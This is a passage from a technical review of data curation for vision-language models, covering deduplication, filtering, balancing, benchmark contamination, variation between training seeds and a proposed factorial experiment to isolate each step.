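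In a follow-up, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), captions from the 2B model trained on curated data were 59 percent shorter than those from the 2B baseline. They mentioned on average 1.98 things that weren't in the image, compared with 2.45 for the baseline. The paper attributes this reduction to brevity and describes the error rates per character as essentially equal. But if the lengths and errors come from the same captions, the curated model's rate is about twice as high, despite its better benchmark scores.

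### Duplicates, quality ratings and test images in FineVision

In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into an open collection of 24 million samples. They trained small models (460 million parameters) and reported the effect of a few individual choices.

They used SSCD to find copies of the same image, with a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. In one experiment, they merged separate questions about the same image into a single conversation, so the model would see the image once with all its questions. This didn't improve performance. The test is relevant to duplicates, but unlike ordinary deduplication, it kept all the text.

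The team also had AI models rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and fit between question and image. Keeping a broad range of data worked better than filtering strictly by these ratings, possibly because ratings differ between subjects. Mathematics scored lower than other categories on all four criteria, so a strict cut-off would remove much of it whether or not the problems were useful.

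About 1 percent of FineVision's images resembled an image in a public benchmark, compared with 2 to 3 percent in three older collections. When the FineVision team removed these images and retrained, the average score fell by 1.6 points for models trained on FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for those trained on the other collections. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two datasets could therefore come from overlap with the benchmarks.

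The drop may overstate how much the models had memorised, because a training question can be useful even if its image appears in a test with a different question. SSCD also wrongly matched some different charts made from the same template, even at this stricter threshold. DatologyAI's procedure usually removes a sample only if both its image and its text match a test question, and it removed just 0.19 percent of the data.

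FineVision also offers a hint about balance. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how evenly each collection's SSCD embeddings vary in different directions, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in direction $i$. With two directions, variation of 5 and 5 gives a ratio of 2, while 9 and 1 gives only 1.2.

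| Collection | Images | Participation ratio | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5M | 87 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0M | 129 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4M | 153 | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 17.3M | 183 | 49.6 |

The more evenly varied collections gave better models. However, the comparison covers only four collections, which also differ in size, subjects and style of answer, so it doesn't show that resampling a fixed collection to make it more even would help.

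### Mixing kinds of data

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) extends DataComp's approach to generative models. It gathers 160 datasets totalling 6 trillion tokens and holds training fixed so that researchers can compare ways of filtering, mixing, formatting and sampling the data. The models range from 1 to 8 billion parameters and train on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens.

One study found that the mixture of image-caption pairs, documents with images, plain text, and instructions with answers mattered more than filtering. Mixtures with a large share of instructions had an advantage over those dominated by captions, and it grew with scale. An 8B model trained on the best mixture averaged 63.6 percent over 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than one trained on FineVision.

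This is consistent with the evidence that filtering helps CLIP. Many published datasets have already gone through some filtering, so another filter has less to remove. Instructions also resemble the test questions, while captions show a model how to describe a picture but not how to answer in the expected form. Choosing how much instruction data to use is also different from balancing the concepts within web captions, which MetaCLIP and Llama 3 do.

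Farina and colleagues built the benchmark partly because little is public about other models' data. Developers of leading models often describe their data pipelines in little detail, according to *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project summary from EuroHPC JU, the European body that supplied computing time.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using CLIP scores to filter large amounts of medium-quality data, generative models to select from smaller, better collections, and image matching to remove near-duplicates of test images. Its overview of the pipeline doesn't include results with and without these steps. *Cosmos 3* (2026) covers models for robots and other physical systems. Its developers removed 4.23 percent of their samples as near-duplicates, used the model Gemma 4 to judge the rest, and checked how much data remained for each skill so that filtering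 wouldn't remove too much of any one. These figures don't show how the filtering affected the trained model's accuracy.

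## Which experiments isolate the effect of a single step

To isolate the effect of one step, researchers must compare two models whose training differs only in that step. This is hard to arrange because deduplication, filtering and balancing usually change a dataset's size as well as its contents. DatologyAI changed four parts of its pipeline at once, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

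### Defining the effect of a step

Let $d$, $f$ and $b$ equal 1 if a developer deduplicates, filters and balances a pool, and 0 if not. Let $A(d,f,b)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the result. If the pool, the model and the training settings stay the same, the effect of deduplication is

$$\Delta_d(f,b)=A(1,f,b)-A(0,f,b)$$

Deduplication therefore has four effects, one for each combination of the other two steps.

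The measured effect of a step also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Training for $E$ epochs on $N$ pairs uses $S=N\times E$ samples, so a step that halves $N$ must either halve $S$ or double $E$. Holding $E$ fixed shows whether a smaller dataset works as well with less training. Holding $S$ fixed shows which dataset is better for the same amount of training. Comparing the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size, trained for just as long, holds $N$, $E$ and $S$ fixed and shows whether the step chose better pairs. Keeping the top tenth of DataComp's medium pool by CLIP score adds 2.2 points on ImageNet compared with the full pool at the same $S$, and 9.1 points compared with a random subset of the same size.

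Three of the experiments described earlier tested all four combinations of applying or omitting two steps. Gadre and colleagues ran the first and third in the table, and Ghosh and colleagues ran the second. All the models were trained on 128 million samples, and the table shows their ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Steps | Neither | First step only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication (T = 0.2) and CLIP-score filter | 17.6 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
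| Balanced batches and CLIP-score filter | 17.3 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| Balancing by object class and combined filter | 17.6 | 3.8 | 29.7 | 3.4 |

Alone, deduplication adds 2.4 points and filtering adds 10.9, but together they add 11.3, which is 2.0 less than the sum. Deduplication would therefore appear to add 2.4 points if applied before filtering but only 0.4 if applied after. The gains from balanced batches and filtering overlap by 1.8 points. The third row shows little about overlap because training became unstable in both balanced runs.

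### Training length and repetition

In the main experiments of Abbas and colleagues and of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models given smaller datasets were also trained for fewer steps, whereas in DataComp they repeat the data more often.

Training length can determine which dataset looks best. In one experiment, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* kept the learning rate constant so that its usual decline would not affect comparisons within a run. Early in training, the model trained only on the 30 percent of pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest did best. Later, a model trained on a mixture of those pairs and the whole pool overtook it.

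Repetition complicates another DataComp test of balancing. Gadre and colleagues took English captions that mention a category from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and drew 128 million samples from them. The chance of drawing pair $i$ was proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j\in T_i}N_j^{\alpha-1}$$

where $T_i$ is the set of categories in the caption and $N_j$ is the number of pairs that mention category $j$. With $\alpha=1$, every pair has the same chance. With $\alpha=0$, a pair from a category with 1,000 examples has 1,000 times the chance of a pair from a category with a million. Because the weight is an average, captions that mention many categories gain no automatic advantage, as they do in MetaCLIP.

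| α | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most balanced) | 13.6% | 0.209 |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 0.269 |
| 1 (original proportions) | 24.5% | 0.293 |
| 1.2 (common categories favoured) | 23.1% | 0.289 |

Here balancing lowered accuracy, whereas MetaCLIP's rule and cluster sampling raised it. The researchers discarded examples that came up more than 100 times, but the balanced samples still repeated rare pairs much more often than the other samples. The test therefore can't separate the effect of an even mix from that of repetition. Wrong matches may also have lowered accuracy, since the program assigned each word only its most likely meaning.

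### Knowledge from the filter's training data

Xu and colleagues call filtering by CLIP score "a form of distilling" OpenAI's private dataset, so some of the gain may come from what CLIP learned from that dataset rather than from better use of the pool.

In the small-scale self-filtering test described earlier, training on the top 30 percent of pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP raised the 38-task average from 13.5 to 15.8. When a model trained on the whole pool chose the pairs instead, the average rose to 14.6, and two more rounds brought it to 15.6. Filtering without outside knowledge thus achieved about half of the gain in one round and nearly all of it after three. This comparison does not count the computation used to train the filters.

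Filtering with an existing model can also carry that model's knowledge gaps into the dataset. OpenAI's CLIP does poorly on subjects that appeared after it was trained, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle, so filtering with it may remove good image-text pairs about them.

Maini and colleagues avoided this confounder by using the same model to score the masked and unmasked images they compared. MetaCLIP avoids it altogether by selecting data with word counts instead of a trained model.

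### Selection with the test in view

DataComp's rules let participants use the category names and training images of its test tasks, but not the test images or a model's predictions on them. A filter that follows these rules can still favour one test. One DataComp baseline sampled clusters of images in proportion to the square root of the number of ImageNet images in each. Its model reached 26.9 percent on ImageNet, 4.3 points more than with the language and caption-length rules alone. The average over the 38 tasks barely changed, from 0.285 to 0.284, and the retrieval score fell from 0.251 to 0.216.

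A small amount of data resembling a test set can substantially raise accuracy on that test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Although these images made up only 0.6 percent of the data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.1 to 68.7 percent. Accuracy on ObjectNet, the test of objects in unusual positions, fell by 0.8 points.

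They also selected the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet-style test sets. A model trained on these roughly matched one trained on all of LAION-200M, with half the training. A filter that happens to favour such images could therefore look very efficient on these tests but be less useful for others.

### Training images that resemble test images

The experiment on test sketches described earlier was one of a series in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images. For each test image $t$, they removed every LAION image $x$ that satisfied

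$$s(t,x)>\max_{z}s(t,z)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two CLIP image embeddings and $z$ runs over ImageNet's training images. If the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60, a LAION sketch at 0.70 is too close and one at 0.55 can stay.

They applied this rule to one test set at a time, then to six together, and trained a new model on each resulting dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

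| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketches | Artworks | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without close matches to sketches | 8.3M | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without close matches to artworks | 5.7M | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Without close matches to ObjectNet | 0.3M | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Without close matches to all six tests | 12.4M | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

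The loss of data alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores on sketches and artworks, because ImageNet accuracy barely changed. But close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's ability, because a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score only about 14 percent on the sketches.

Close matches to test images can bias a comparison if a selection step changes how often the model sees them. Suppose a filter keeps 30 percent of a pool, including all of the close matches, and the number of samples seen in training stays fixed. The model will see each match about 3.3 times as often as it would without the filter. Deduplication can have the opposite effect by removing extra copies of a test image.

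Gadre and colleagues reduced this risk by removing near-duplicates of test images, about 2.8 percent of their downloads, before creating CommonPool. Their detector was imperfect, so some copies probably remain, and it wasn't meant to remove images that merely resemble the test images.

DatologyAI's narrower rule usually required both image and text to match. The thresholds were an image similarity of 0.95 and an overlap with 80 percent of the short word sequences in a test question and its answer. The rule can't remove what the language model had already memorised in its earlier training, but this limitation applies to both sides of DatologyAI's comparison.

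### Random variation between runs

Two models trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine both. Xu and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ImageNet for their ViT-B/32 models.

Scores on individual tests can be much less stable than averages. In the comparison of balancing thresholds, accuracy on FER-2013, a test of facial expressions, was 39.7 percent at a threshold of 15,000, 35.9 at 20,000 and 23.0 at 35,000, but 37.0 without any balancing. On average over 26 tasks, 20,000 beat 35,000 by 0.4 points. FER-2013 alone contributed 0.5 points to that difference, so the advantage of 20,000 depends on this one test.

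Results also vary between models trained on nearly identical data. Four of the datasets in the test-similarity experiment were missing fewer than 400,000 of the 201 million images. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 68.6 to 68.9 percent across these datasets, but ObjectNet accuracy ranged from 43.7 to 45.3 percent. A one-point difference on ObjectNet between two single runs is therefore little evidence of a real effect.

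DataComp tested two filters that selected images resembling those in ImageNet-21K and kept the top 30 percent by CLIP score, one using ViT-B/32 scores and the other ViT-L/14 scores. At the medium scale, the resulting models differed by 0.8 points on ImageNet. At the large scale, they scored 60.5 and 50.6 percent. A faulty run seems more likely than a real difference of 10 points, but the paper reports no repeat run to check this.

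DatologyAI did three runs of each 2B model. Across those runs, the average score over 20 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points with the original data and less than 0.1 with the new data, so the gain of 11.7 points is not plausibly due to chance. On single benchmarks, the standard deviation with the original data ranged from 0.1 points on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, to 11.5 on RefCOCO, which tests locating objects. Confirming small gains on the less stable benchmarks would take more than three runs.

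### Small and large scales

Many data-selection experiments use small training runs, so their value depends on whether the results hold at larger scales. Gadre and colleagues checked this by measuring the correlation between their filters' rankings at different scales. A correlation of 1 would mean that the filters ranked in the same order at both scales compared.

| Scales compared | ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks |
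|---|---|---|
| small and medium | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| small and large | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| medium and large | 0.85 | 0.88 |

They report no correlation with the xlarge scale, where they list results for only seven datasets.

A filter's effect can also change with scale even when the ranking is stable. Keeping the top tenth of pairs by CLIP score lowered ImageNet accuracy from 2.5 to 2.1 percent at the small scale, but raised it from 17.6 to 19.8 percent at medium and from 45.9 to 52.8 percent at large. The smaller tests therefore underestimated the benefit at large scale. Keeping the top 30 percent produced less than half as large a gain at xlarge as at medium, so the medium-scale test overestimated the benefit of that looser filter.

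### How well the main studies isolate each step

The table sorts the main comparisons by how well they isolate a step. "Partly" marks a controlled comparison in which something besides the intended change could explain some of the result. "Reported only" means no published comparison separates the step from the rest of the pipeline.

| Comparison | Same samples seen | Same dataset size | What else could matter | Isolated? |
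|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues: deduplicated data or a random subset | Approximately | Approximately | The data had already passed a filter | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues: images without text or a random subset | Yes | Yes | The mix of subjects may also change | Yes |
| Maini and colleagues: masked or ordinary CLIP score | Yes | Yes | Both use the same scoring model | Yes |
| *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*: self-filtering or the whole pool | Yes, including the filter's training | Yes, but some pairs count twice | Scoring takes extra computation | Yes |
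| Gadre and colleagues: deduplication or the whole pool | Yes | No | They kept the copy with the best CLIP score | Partly |
| Gadre and colleagues: CLIP-score filter or the whole pool | Yes | No, but random subsets help | Knowledge from the scoring model | Partly |
| Fang and colleagues: DFN or DataComp's best filter | Yes | No | Private data and training on ImageNet | Partly |
| Xu and colleagues: balanced or unbalanced data | Yes | Yes | Balanced data have richer captions | Partly |
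| Ghosh and colleagues: balanced or random batches | Yes | Same pool | Some images repeat more often | Partly |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models*: new or original data | Yes, measured in tokens | Not stated | Four changes at once | Reported only |
| Meta: the Llama 3 pipeline | No comparison | No comparison | All steps together | Reported only |

The experiments isolate SemDeDup's advantage over random removal well, but they only partly isolate the accuracy gain from deduplicating raw web data. The total effect of filtering with OpenAI's scores is clear, but it is less clear how much comes from discarding bad pairs and how much from OpenAI's earlier training. The self-filtering experiment supports a smaller benefit from filtering without outside knowledge, but only at DataComp's two smallest scales.

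MetaCLIP's comparison isolates the effect of the whole balancing rule, but not the effect of an even mix of concepts. Meta reports benefits from deduplication and resampling in Llama 3, and DatologyAI reports the contributions of the separate steps in its pipeline, but these reports are the only evidence for either.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests all three steps in every combination. *20/20 Vision Language Models* describes most earlier studies of vision-language models as changing one aspect of the data at a time, and some recent ones as combining two.

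A factorial experiment would fill this gap. With deduplication, filtering and balancing each on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 datasets, and training three models with different seeds on each takes 24 runs. The average effect of deduplication would then be

$$\bar{\Delta}_d=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{f,b}\Delta_d(f,b)$$

This average compares 12 runs with deduplication to 12 without it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of the average is $\sigma\sqrt{1/12+1/12}$, or $0.41\sigma$. The estimate of deduplication's effect after both other steps uses only three runs with deduplication and three without, so its standard error is $0.82\sigma$.

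With MetaCLIP's $\sigma$ of 0.1 points on ImageNet, these errors are 0.04 and 0.08 points, small enough to detect a gain of 0.4 points. A gain in the 38-task average would be harder to detect, because that average varied by about 1 point between seeds in the self-filtering experiment, which would give errors of 0.4 and 0.8 points.

At DataComp's medium scale, one run takes $9.5\times10^{17}$ multiply-accumulate operations, so 24 runs take about $2.3\times10^{19}$, less than the $2.6\times10^{19}$ of a single large-scale run. A small-scale run uses a tenth of the computation of a medium-scale run and takes four GPU-hours, so the 24 runs should take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, plus data preparation time.

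The details of the design would matter:

- Deduplication should keep a random copy from each group, so that it doesn't also act as a CLIP-score filter.
- The filter should use a fixed score threshold. If it kept the top 30 percent, deduplication would change which scores pass.
- Balancing should thin out common concepts without repeating rare pairs.
- The pool should contain whole groups of duplicates, because DataComp's random sampling breaks up most small groups.

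The eight datasets would still differ in size. To control for this, researchers could also train on a random subset of the same size as each of the seven processed datasets. With three seeds again, this would add 21 runs and bring the total to $4.3\times10^{19}$ operations, or about 1.6 large-scale runs. To check whether the results hold with more training and a bigger model, they could train one model on each of the eight combinations at the large scale. That would take about $2.1\times10^{20}$ operations, a fifth of one xlarge run.
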